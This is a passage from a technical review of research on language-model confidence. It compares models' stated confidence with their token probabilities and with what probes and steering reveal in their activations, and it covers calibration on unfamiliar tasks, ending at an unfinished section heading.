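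Patching does not rule out that the line break holds a summary of the answer rather than a level of confidence. To test this, the researchers swapped activations between questions. When they took the line-break activations from a question Gemma had answered with low confidence and inserted them into one it had answered with high confidence, its stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. To control for the disruption that any foreign activations might cause, they also swapped activations between questions with similar confidence. The effect on stated confidence was largest at layer 26.

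The remaining experiment blocked attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones, between chosen pairs of tokens. With a short prompt that asked for a figure from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the figures, no more than a control did. Blocking the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and from there to the colon.

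In the longer prompt, cutting the direct link between the line break and the colon had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues think the information took other routes through the hundred or more tokens in between. When they blocked every later token from attending to the line break, 20% of the choices changed.

They found a similar pattern with figures from 0 to 100, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers, gave similar results for patching and swapping. But disrupting its line break made no difference, probably because its reasoning also contained information about confidence.

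Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored confidence is just a copy of the answer's token probabilities. They summarized these probabilities in six ways, including the average and the lowest. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Gemma's stated confidence must therefore draw on something besides the token probabilities, which they interpret as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

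The additional information didn't make stated confidence a better predictor of correctness than the average token probability of the answer alone (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). A quantity can explain why a model says "Likely" in one case and "Almost certain" in another, yet be a poor predictor of whether the model is right.

These experiments are strong evidence against one version of the imitation view, in which a model picks a phrase that suits the occasion only after it is asked for its confidence. They are weaker evidence against a subtler version, in which the activations at the line break record how sure a person would sound after giving that answer to that question. If that were true, steering, patching, swapping and blocking would all give the same results. The prompt also began with a statement that Gemma would see an answer it had given before, which may have led it to evaluate the answer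 before the request for a rating.

### Confidence in what?

A follow-up by the lead researcher, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that a model's stated confidence tracks whether it will commit to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Eight post-trained models answered questions and stated their confidence. In a separate step that they had not been told about, each model saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain and say "I don't know".

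If stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should predict the decision about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right. Across 46 combinations of model, questions and prompt, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For token probability, the average difference was close to zero. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, token probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68.

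Part of this gap may arise because models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. If a model withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below some cutoff, that confidence would perfectly predict which answers it withheld but only roughly predict which were correct, even if it was a genuine estimate. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64 in the models that didn't reason first, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance.

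The activations showed a similar pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the token after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had any sign that it would have to decide. A probe for correctness at the same token reached 0.66. Steering Gemma 4 along a pattern specific to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

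That conclusion may distinguish too sharply between readiness and a bad estimate. People who are mistaken about a fact state high confidence and stand by their answer, so the error in their estimate predicts their decision but not whether they are right. A persistent misjudgment in a model would produce the same pattern. The results do show that stated confidence contains a stable component that affects what the model does next but is almost unrelated to whether its answer is correct. Whether to call this component readiness or a bad estimate is partly a question of terminology, and Kumaran accepts that a poorly calibrated signal can still count as confidence.

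### Do the findings conflict?

The studies of training text and the studies of activations concern different steps, so both could be right about the same model. A model has to learn from people that confidence goes on a scale, what the words on the scale mean, and which figures are normal to write. The figure it gives may still depend on an internal state that formed as it processed its own answer. Text about confidence would then influence the stated figure, as Xia and colleagues found in OLMo 2 13B, but the figure would also vary with the model's own evaluation of each answer, as in Gemma.

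Some evidence supports this division directly. In Gemma 3 27B, activations at the same line break affected the model's choice both when it had to answer in words and when it had to answer in numbers, so the state behind the choice is not tied to a particular way of speaking. In the mistakes that Belem and colleagues found, the model also seems to combine a human scale for the word with its own belief, which shifts the number up or down.

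If a model copied only the scale, its miscalibration might be easy to correct. Suppose it writes "90%" whenever its internal estimate is 60%, and "95%" whenever the estimate is 80%. It is overconfident, but its figures still rank the answers correctly, and relabelling them would restore calibration. Relabelling can't do this if the model writes the same figure for nearly every answer. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Gemma 4 31B wrote "100" for more than 98% of its answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

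A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from other measures of its confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above average token probability on the same questions. The worst cases were questions where token probability was spread over several options but the model still stated high confidence. In those cases, at least, the model had information about its uncertainty that its stated confidence did not reflect.

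Relabelling also can't remove the component that predicts commitment but not correctness, because that component changes how the answers rank by confidence. Learning a human scale therefore doesn't explain it. Kumaran suggests that post-training may be responsible, by rewarding models for appropriate caution and style without tying their confidence closely to correctness, but the experiments did not test this. If post-training is the cause, the component should be weaker or absent in base models.

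Nearly all of this evidence comes from post-trained models. Neither Xia and colleagues nor Kumaran and colleagues tested a base model, and the best evidence on base models, from Zhou and colleagues, concerns phrases that the researchers wrote. Lin and colleagues had to train GPT-3 further before studying the confidence it stated. A base model that has just answered a trivia question may form the same kind of internal state as Gemma, but it has not been rewarded in training for putting that state into words. Many other patterns in its training text could also lead it to write "I'm sure".

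Kumaran and colleagues propose varying the persona in the prompt, which they did not do themselves. Telling the model to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly", for example, would help to separate its estimate from its manner of speaking. If the instruction changed the stated confidence but not the activations at the line break, the persona would affect only how the model reports its estimate. If the activations changed too, what looks like the model's own estimate would depend on the kind of speaker the model is imitating.

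## Do a model's activations hold uncertainty that its output does not show?

A base model may give its most likely token a probability of only 30% because it lacks a fact, or because the text could reasonably continue in many ways. The probability can be the same in both cases, but a probe on the model's activations can often tell them apart. Probes also detect signs of whether an answer is right that are largely missing from the model's stated confidence. It is harder to show that the model uses this information.

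### What a probe can show

To train a probe, researchers run a language model on many questions and save its activations at a chosen layer and token. They label each question with the outcome they want to predict, such as whether the model's answer was right, and fit a classifier to the labels. A linear probe has one adjustable weight for each number in the activations, and its prediction is

σ(w · a + b),

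where a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

Linear probes are deliberately simple. A large classifier could learn to tell whether a question is hard from activations that merely record its wording. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations, so its success suggests that the model has already computed most of what is needed to judge the question's difficulty.

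In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, apparently the base version, at the last token of the prompt. They accepted a probe's prediction only when its confidence was high enough that such predictions had been right about 90% of the time on earlier questions. Under this rule, the probes predicted whether the model would answer or decline on more than 15% of one set of questions and 44% of another. They predicted low-confidence answers on only about 4% of questions, and they failed to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

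Ashok and May attribute that failure to the model's lack of knowledge, because a model needs to know something about the right answer to recognize a wrong one. The 90% standard may also have contributed, since other probes, as in the study by Phillips and colleagues, do better than chance at this task.

Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present in a form a weighted sum can extract. The model may never use it. The probe may also rely on something that correlates with right answers, such as the subject of the question. Researchers check for this by testing the probe on other material, but *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that probing methods differ in their inputs, training data and tests all at once, so it is hard to tell why they succeed.

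Base models' activations also contain information about whether their answers are correct. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) compares base and post-trained versions of Llama and Qwen models. Probes predicted correctness better in the post-trained versions, and larger models had no clear advantage. Post-training therefore seems to make this information easier to extract, although it usually makes the output probabilities less well calibrated.

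### Missing facts and unpredictable text

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence on base models. It contrasts two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is unsure of it lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" could continue in many ways, so a model would be unsure what comes next however much it knew.

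Nobody can label every token of ordinary text in this way, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model from the same family to approximate the labels. They collected tokens on which a small base model had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. They attributed this uncertainty to missing knowledge if the larger model's entropy was near zero, and to unpredictable text if it was as high as the small model's. They then trained a linear probe to separate the two groups using only the small model's activations.

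They trained each probe on Wikipedia text and also tested it on other kinds of text. The table gives each probe's AUROC and the best result from using the small model's entropy alone.

| Small and large base models | Entropy alone, Wikipedia | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, European Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
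| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to exclude several shortcuts. They compared only tokens within a narrow band of the small model's entropy, where the tendency of small and large models to be unsure in the same places almost disappears. They also balanced the two groups so that each preceding token was equally common in both, since any model is often unsure after a full stop. For the LLaMA models, they used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, because the larger model might otherwise be certain only of passages it had memorized.

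A probe could also use a shortcut that is harder to exclude. The tokens that only the larger model could predict tended to be dates, names and technical terms. A probe could do well by recognizing that a date comes next, since a model that is unsure at that point is probably missing a fact. That inference is sensible, but it depends more on the type of text than on what this particular model has learned. The lower scores on code and parliamentary debates suggest that the probes relied partly on features of Wikipedia. *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2026) later found that similar probes also transfer poorly between datasets.

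The main scores also come from an easier task than a practical system would face. Ahdritz and colleagues left out the tokens on which the larger model was only moderately sure. Including these tokens lowered accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B from about 85% to 75%. The larger model also has gaps in its knowledge, so some of the text counted as unpredictable must contain facts that neither model had learned.

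They also drew the distinction without a probe. They took one of the small model's candidate tokens, showed the model a copy of the text completed with that token, and then showed it the unfinished text again. If the model lacks a fact, the hint can supply it, so the model should tend to repeat the hint. But when many continuations are plausible, one earlier document beginning "Vänern is beautiful" is little evidence that the next will begin the same way. How readily LLaMA 7B repeated the hints separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.7, while Pythia models performed at chance.

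LLaMA copied more readily when it lacked knowledge. This result is modest, but it shows that the distinction affected the model's behaviour, which the probes could not show.

### What stated confidence leaves out

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared how often a base model was right with how confident it said it was. They asked Qwen2.5 7B each question 50 times and trained a linear probe on its activations to predict the share of right answers. On new questions, the probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. They then asked the model how confident it was that it could answer, without letting it answer. A second probe, trained to predict the model's stated confidence, explained 85% of its variation.

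The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns, as the cosine between their weight vectors was below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

The angle alone is weak evidence for this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are also nearly at right angles, and probes with different weights can still make similar predictions. Miao and Ungar also computed a direction for confidence by subtracting the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and computed one for accuracy the same way. The cosine between the two directions was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it answered and rated its confidence in the same response. The relationship between accuracy and stated confidence therefore depends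 on the prompt, and seems to be negative in the second case.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, ran a larger comparison of probes with stated confidence, using post-trained models that reason before they answer. They trained a linear probe on activations at the last token before the answer, after the model had finished reasoning. They used TriviaQA questions to train the probe, and tested it on TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions. These are the results for Qwen3 14B, with calibration errors in percentage points.

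| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 17.8 | 1.5 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 52.9 | 1.4 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 43.6 | 7.8 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 66.1 | 7.5 |

The low error on TriviaQA is unsurprising because the probe was trained with log loss on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, which should make it calibrated on such questions. EntityQuestions is a better test because the model was right much less often there, so the probe had to lower its confidence to stay calibrated, without new training. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did on those questions, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812.

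But the probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe separated them with an AUROC of only 0.65. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer, even though the other answers often included a right one. The probe therefore helped little when the most common answer was wrong. In one example, Qwen3 answered that York was the first British city to be European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The correct answer is Glasgow, but the probe gave York a score of 66%.

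*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports the widest gap between what probes detect in a model's activations and what the model says, but it may not be a gap in uncertainty. Goel and colleagues gave post-trained Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and let the model continue. Linear probes distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98, and still scored above 0.91 on types of error they had not been trained on.

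The models' output gave almost no sign of these errors. None of the models hedged except one that reasoned at length before answering. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score, the scores were near 0 or 10, and answers with low scores were wrong about as often as answers with high scores.

However, the same probes did no better than chance at predicting whether a planted error would make the model get a question wrong that it otherwise got right. This suggests that they detected a mistake in the text rather than uncertainty about the coming answer. Regenerating the altered step made the probes flag an error much less often but did not make the final answers more accurate. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be read from the activations, not that it affects what the model writes.

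The result on answers spoiled by a planted error is probably based on few cases. Each model's 258 runs appear to cover 86 problems under three conditions. Without a planted error, the four models that did not reason at length solved 23% to 31% of the problems. The error lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points, a net loss of about three to seven problems for each model.

### Changing the activations

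Experiments like Kumaran and colleagues' steering can test whether a model uses a pattern in its activations. Such experiments have found patterns that affect hedging, refusals and token probabilities, some of them in base models.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction in models' activations that controls how uncertain an answer sounds. They tested only post-trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They had another language model rate how much each answer hedged, then subtracted the average activations for questions that drew confident answers from the average for questions that drew hedged answers. Adding this direction to the activations made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction obtained from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

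How uncertain the models sounded was only loosely related to how much their sampled answers varied in meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Ji and colleagues therefore added the direction when the answers varied but the wording was confident. On average, confidently worded wrong answers fell from 32% to 22% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses. Correct answers fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%, but refusals rose from 19% to 28%.

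A random direction also produces part of this improvement. On TriviaQA, confident errors fell from 23.3% to 19.0% with the hedging direction and to 20.1% with a random one. The difference was much larger on another set of questions, NQ-Open, where confident errors fell from 40.2% to 26.2% with the hedging direction and to 35.2% with a random one.

Miao and Ungar found a comparable direction for stated percentages in base models. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, average stated confidence on trivia was 48%. Adding the direction raised it to as much as 88%, and subtracting it lowered it to 18%. Applying the base model's direction to the post-trained version raised average confidence from 88% to 96% or lowered it to 11%. Pretraining had evidently produced a direction that controls stated confidence, and post-training left it largely in place.

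In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied base versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and found patterns that are closer to knowledge itself. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few active patterns, or features, out of many thousands. They counted a person, film, song or city as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

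In all four categories, some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones. In the smaller model, for example, one feature was active on the film *12 Angry Men* and another on the invented *20 Angry Men*. The features for unknown names were also active more often on songs released after the models' training ended.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features in the post-trained version of the smaller model. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker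 in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affect how the model recalls facts. In the plain factual prompts used with the base models, certain attention heads carry information from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the feature for unknown names made them attend less to known names too.

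Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model. Features for being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Anthropic's team could change these features to make the model answer as though it knew things it didn't, or decline questions it could have answered. The team also traced one invented answer to a failure of this mechanism, in which a researcher's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal although the model could not recall any paper that person had written. The mechanism seems to register familiarity, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer. The team did not show that the same circuit exists in a base model.

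The remaining example concerns token probabilities, which matter most for the calibration of base models. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer of several base models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. A model rescales its activations to a standard size just before it computes its token probabilities. Some neurons, which they call entropy neurons, add a large component that has almost no direct effect on any token. The rescaling then shrinks everything else, which has much the same effect as raising the temperature.

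Stolfo and colleagues held the neurons at their average activity to measure their effect. This changed confidence but mostly left the most likely token the same. One neuron in GPT-2 made the model slightly less confident when it was right and prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong. The neuron was especially active on repeated passages, where the model becomes very sure of the next token. When the researchers kept its activity from rising on these passages, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%.

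They also found neurons that move a model's predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in its training text. Those frequencies are a sensible fallback when a base model has little else to go on. Like the adjustments in the argument from training loss, both kinds of neuron change the model's confidence without supplying new facts. They help to explain why token probabilities are calibrated, but they are not a hidden store of uncertainty, because their effect is visible in the output.

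### Would predicting human text require these features?

We would expect a model that only imitates human text to have entropy neurons, because they are a simple way to avoid the extra loss that overconfidence causes. We might also expect it to have features for unknown names. A model that recognizes that it has no information about someone can spread its probability over many birthplaces and rely more on whatever the document mentions. Finding such features in a base model is therefore not evidence against the view that it learned everything by imitation.

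This does count against the simpler view that the model copies people's uncertainty. As with birthdays, the writer of an obscure player's biography knows the facts, so a model that copied the writer's certainty would not need a feature that marks the player as unknown.

This argument is weaker if the feature responds to fame. Famous people are familiar to both models and human readers because they appear often in the training text, so a feature for famous names would mostly respond to the same names as a feature for names the model knows. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by the model's own success but did not compare equally famous names. If another model's activations predicted this model's successes just as well, general difficulty would be enough to explain the result.

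Another feature suggests that a model may represent human language about ignorance and its own errors in the same way. In a post-trained Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature whose activity before an answer predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The model may have learned the concept of something being unknown from such passages and applied it to its own answers. Or the feature may respond to questions that people would describe as having no known answer, which the model also tends to get wrong.

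The imitation reading fits the direction for stated confidence better. Miao and Ungar report that they found this direction by giving a base model the same questions under 11 different instructions about how confident to be, then comparing its activations when it stated high and low confidence. The model's knowledge was the same each time, so the main difference was how it had been told to speak. The direction controls the percentages a base model writes but is only weakly related to its accuracy, as we would expect if the model had learned separately how confident people sound and how likely its own answers are to be right.

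## Does calibration survive on unfamiliar tasks?

A model can learn from people how uncertain to be on familiar questions. On an unfamiliar task, people may find different parts hard than the model does, or they may never have written about it. If the model's confidence still tracks its accuracy on such a task, it must be doing something other than imitating human uncertainty.

A model that loses calibration on an unfamiliar task may still discriminate, meaning that it gives higher confidence to questions it is more likely to answer correctly. Suppose a model is right on 90% of one type of question and 50% of another, but states 60% confidence for the first type and 20% for the second. Its calibration error is 30 points, but it still distinguishes the two types, and adding 30 points to every figure would fix its calibration. Models mostly fail in this way on unfamiliar tasks. They still rank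 questions in roughly the right order, although their overall level of confidence is wrong.

### Arithmetic, where GPT-3's strengths differ from people's

Lin and colleagues ran an early test in 2022 with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They wrote 21 kinds of arithmetic task and divided them further by number of digits and number format. GPT-3 first answered the questions, and was then trained further only to state its confidence in those fixed answers.

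The training questions covered addition, subtraction and related tasks such as rounding. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence figure. One test set contained multiplication and division, and the second contained questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3 did much better on the second set, with a median accuracy across question types of 65%, compared with 21% on the training questions. To stay calibrated, it had to become more confident on material it had not trained on.

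The table compares GPT-3's stated confidence with three alternatives. The first is the token probability of its answer, without further training. The second is the probability of "True" after the answer, from a version of GPT-3 trained to predict whether answers were right. The third is the constant confidence level that scored best on the training questions. Lower numbers are better throughout, and calibration errors are in percentage points.

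| Source of confidence | Brier score, many right answers | Calibration error, many right answers | Brier score, multiplication and division | Calibration error, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 0.220 | 16.4 | 0.155 | 19.0 |
| Stated as one of five words | 0.290 | 24.0 | 0.127 | 10.6 |
| Token probability | 0.374 | 33.7 | 0.104 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.337 | 38.4 | 0.117 | 7.1 |
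| Constant | 0.341 | 31.1 | 0.153 | 8.5 |

Stated numbers did best by a wide margin on the questions with many right answers, but on multiplication and division they were the worst calibrated of the five, behind even the constant. Lin and colleagues describe the model as moderately calibrated under a substantial shift, which fits the first test better than the second.

The stated numbers kept some discrimination on both tests. The constant's scores imply that GPT-3 answered about 57% of the many-answer questions and about 18% of the multiplication and division questions correctly. A constant equal to those true rates, which nobody could choose without seeing the results, would have Brier scores of about 0.244 and 0.146. The stated numbers scored better than that on the many-answer questions and worse on multiplication and division. But the part of a Brier score that comes from miscalibration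 is at least the square of the calibration error. Subtracting that part leaves at most about 0.193 and 0.119 for the stated numbers, which is better than the ideal constant on both tests.

GPT-3's level of confidence seems to have come largely from its training examples. The model was underconfident on the many-answer questions, which makes sense after training on questions it mostly got wrong. It also seemed to write only confidence figures that had appeared in its training. When Lin and colleagues trained it on multiplication and division instead, where figures above 50% were rare, its calibration error on the many-answer questions rose to 40.7 points, slightly worse than a baseline that always gave the same figure.

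For the version that used words, the researchers first tried five labels from "lowest" to "highest". They then tried five arbitrary names, "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", and kept the names because they worked very slightly better. Since people don't use these names to express levels of confidence, this version of GPT-3 could not rely on how people use confidence words, and must have connected each name to something it could detect in the questions and answers.

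The model may have detected only the type of question. Lin and colleagues labelled each training example with GPT-3's accuracy on that type, not with whether the particular answer was right. As they point out, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 does poorly on most two-digit multiplications. A model trained on such labels learns to judge which kinds of arithmetic GPT-3 is bad at. That is information about GPT-3 rather than people, but it doesn't show much about whether a model can recognize its individual mistakes.

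The paper tests whether simple rules could explain the results, using a small statistical model trained on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. This model's Brier scores were 0.297 on the many-answer questions and 0.177 on multiplication and division. On the many-answer questions, the word version was barely better (0.290), but the number version was clearly better (0.220). The comparison was also weak, because the statistical model had seen only addition and subtraction and so couldn't learn how hard division is. GPT-3 could have learned that from its pretraining text, or from a general sense of which calculations are difficult.

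The most informative result about base models comes from a test of GPT-3 without further training. Lin and colleagues put up to 50 of the training examples in its prompt, with a new selection for each question, and took a weighted average of the confidence figures to which it assigned the highest probability. With only a few examples, GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated. It began to improve at 25, and at 50 it was almost as well calibrated as the version trained on more than 2,500. Because 50 examples cover a tiny share of the possible tasks and difficulty levels, Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already had features related to its chances of being right and learned how to use them from the examples.

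### From trivia to other tasks

P(IK), the trained prediction of whether a model will answer correctly, uses no confidence words. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a base model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added the question to the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". Log loss on these labels pushes the prediction for that question towards 67%. Unlike Lin and colleagues' labels, these differ from one question to the next.

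The largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. Kadavath and colleagues then applied it to tasks it had not been trained on, and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, filling in the last word of a passage, and writing Python functions. Neither version was trained on math word problems.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
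|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.151 | 0.87 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.194 | 0.99 | 0.042 |
| Missing word | 0.61 | 0.431 | 0.85 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.164 | 0.88 | 0.109 |
| Word problems | 0.62 | 0.200 | 0.75 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic is the clearest case of discrimination without calibration. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) separated the arithmetic problems the model could solve from those it couldn't better than it separated trivia questions. But its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, and training on arithmetic cut this to 0.042. Its AUROC was already 0.93 before that training, so much of the improvement must have come from correcting the overall level of its probabilities.

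The high AUROC is less impressive because the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is easy to see. Subtracting 5,071 from 7,781 is obviously harder than adding 36 and 32. A passage with a missing word or an unfinished Python function gives fewer clues to its difficulty, and P(IK) transferred much less well to those tasks.

On the missing-word task, P(IK) was low for every passage. Its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get, so the model must have been able to answer most of the passages. Here too, the error was mostly in the overall level of confidence, but the AUROC of 0.61 shows that P(IK) was also weak at separating the passages the model could answer from those it couldn't. P(IK) was usually underconfident on new tasks, but on the word problems, more varied training turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

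P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information, although the model had not been trained on such prompts either. When Kadavath and colleagues asked "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Adding an article also raised P(IK) on average across trivia questions, and shorter articles, in which the answer is presumably easier to find, raised it more.

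P(IK) also tended to rise as hints for the word problems revealed more of a correct solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer still raised it, but less than good hints did, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

In the rodeo example the question stays the same, so P(IK) must reflect whether the answer is available, and not only how obscure the question is. This doesn't show self-knowledge, because a person could also see that the article makes the question easy. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models to look for information specific to one of them, and found only a small effect.

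### Names that nobody has written about

Names that a researcher has just made up are a cleaner test of imitation than names from fiction, because no human text expresses any doubt about them. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that fictional places and medicines are likely to have appeared in training text. A model can learn from such text that Sherlock Holmes, for example, isn't real.

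*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asks a model, with its reasoning switched off, whether a thing is real or fictional, and compares the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next token. The model gave "real" an average probability of 94.6% for real things and 0.8% for invented ones. Copying human doubt about these particular names can't explain that difference.

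Recognizing that a name is unfamiliar could explain this result, and the features that Ferrando and colleagues found for unknown names would be enough for that. The result is also mainly about discrimination rather than calibration, because every item was either plainly real or invented, and the model never had to judge a case where 60% confidence was appropriate.

This ability was fragile. When the researchers trained 25 versions of the model, each on a single false fact, the average gap between confidence in real things and confidence in invented ones fell from 93.8 to 62.0 points, even though the false facts were unrelated to the names tested. Confidence in real things hardly changed, so these versions must have given invented things, on average, about a one-in-three probability of being real.

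*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used real names, fictional names, and made-up names such as "Dornwick Plateau", after checking on the web that the made-up ones matched nothing. It discarded five names that a post-trained model put on the wrong side of 50% and kept 146. Four of the five were made up, so the model's mistakes were mostly on names that human text couldn't have helped with.

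### Odds stated in the prompt

Some prompts contain all the information needed to determine how confident a model should be. If a bag holds 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones, a marble drawn at random has an 85% chance of being blue. A model is unlikely to have read about that bag, so it has to work out the 85% from the numbers in the prompt.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested eight open models in base and post-trained versions. In one task, the text described drawing a whole number at random from a short range, so every number in the range was equally likely. A perfectly calibrated model would have given its top number a probability of 23% on average. The base models gave it 28%, and the post-trained versions gave it 66%, even though their prompts included an instruction to match the odds.

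This is the best result for base models with explicit odds, but equal odds are the easiest case, because a model that had no basis for predicting the next number would also spread its probability evenly over the plausible ones.

The base models did badly on the marble task, which required unequal odds. Part of the problem was measurement, since they put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours combined and the rest on other continuations. The post-trained models mostly named one of the two colours but put too much probability on a single colour. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave red 99.7%. None of the post-trained models did as well as a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour. Their choices also depended on which colours the prompt named and in what order, neither of which affects the odds.

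Lovering and colleagues found one possible trace of imitation in the base models. They counted how often each number appears in a large collection of web text. The more the two numbers of marbles in a prompt differed in frequency, the worse the base models' calibration was, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71. The frequency of numbers in text may therefore interfere with how the models use the odds in the prompt. However, small numbers are more common than large ones, so prompts with a big difference in frequency often have lopsided odds too. A model that stayed near 50% on every prompt would also do worst when the odds were lopsided.

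*Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) tested two post-trained models, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model, with simpler instructions. When told to flip a coin, both models answered "heads" every time, with a probability of almost 100%. Telling them that the coin was fair lowered that probability by less than half a percentage point. When told to roll a die, both always answered 4.

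These results don't show that the models have the odds wrong, only how they choose. A person asked to name the result of an imaginary coin flip can say "heads" while knowing that tails was just as likely. Wagner and Abend's argument about rewards would lead us to expect this near-certainty from post-trained models. It also means their token probabilities are no guide to the odds in cases like these.

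### Predicting income from census data

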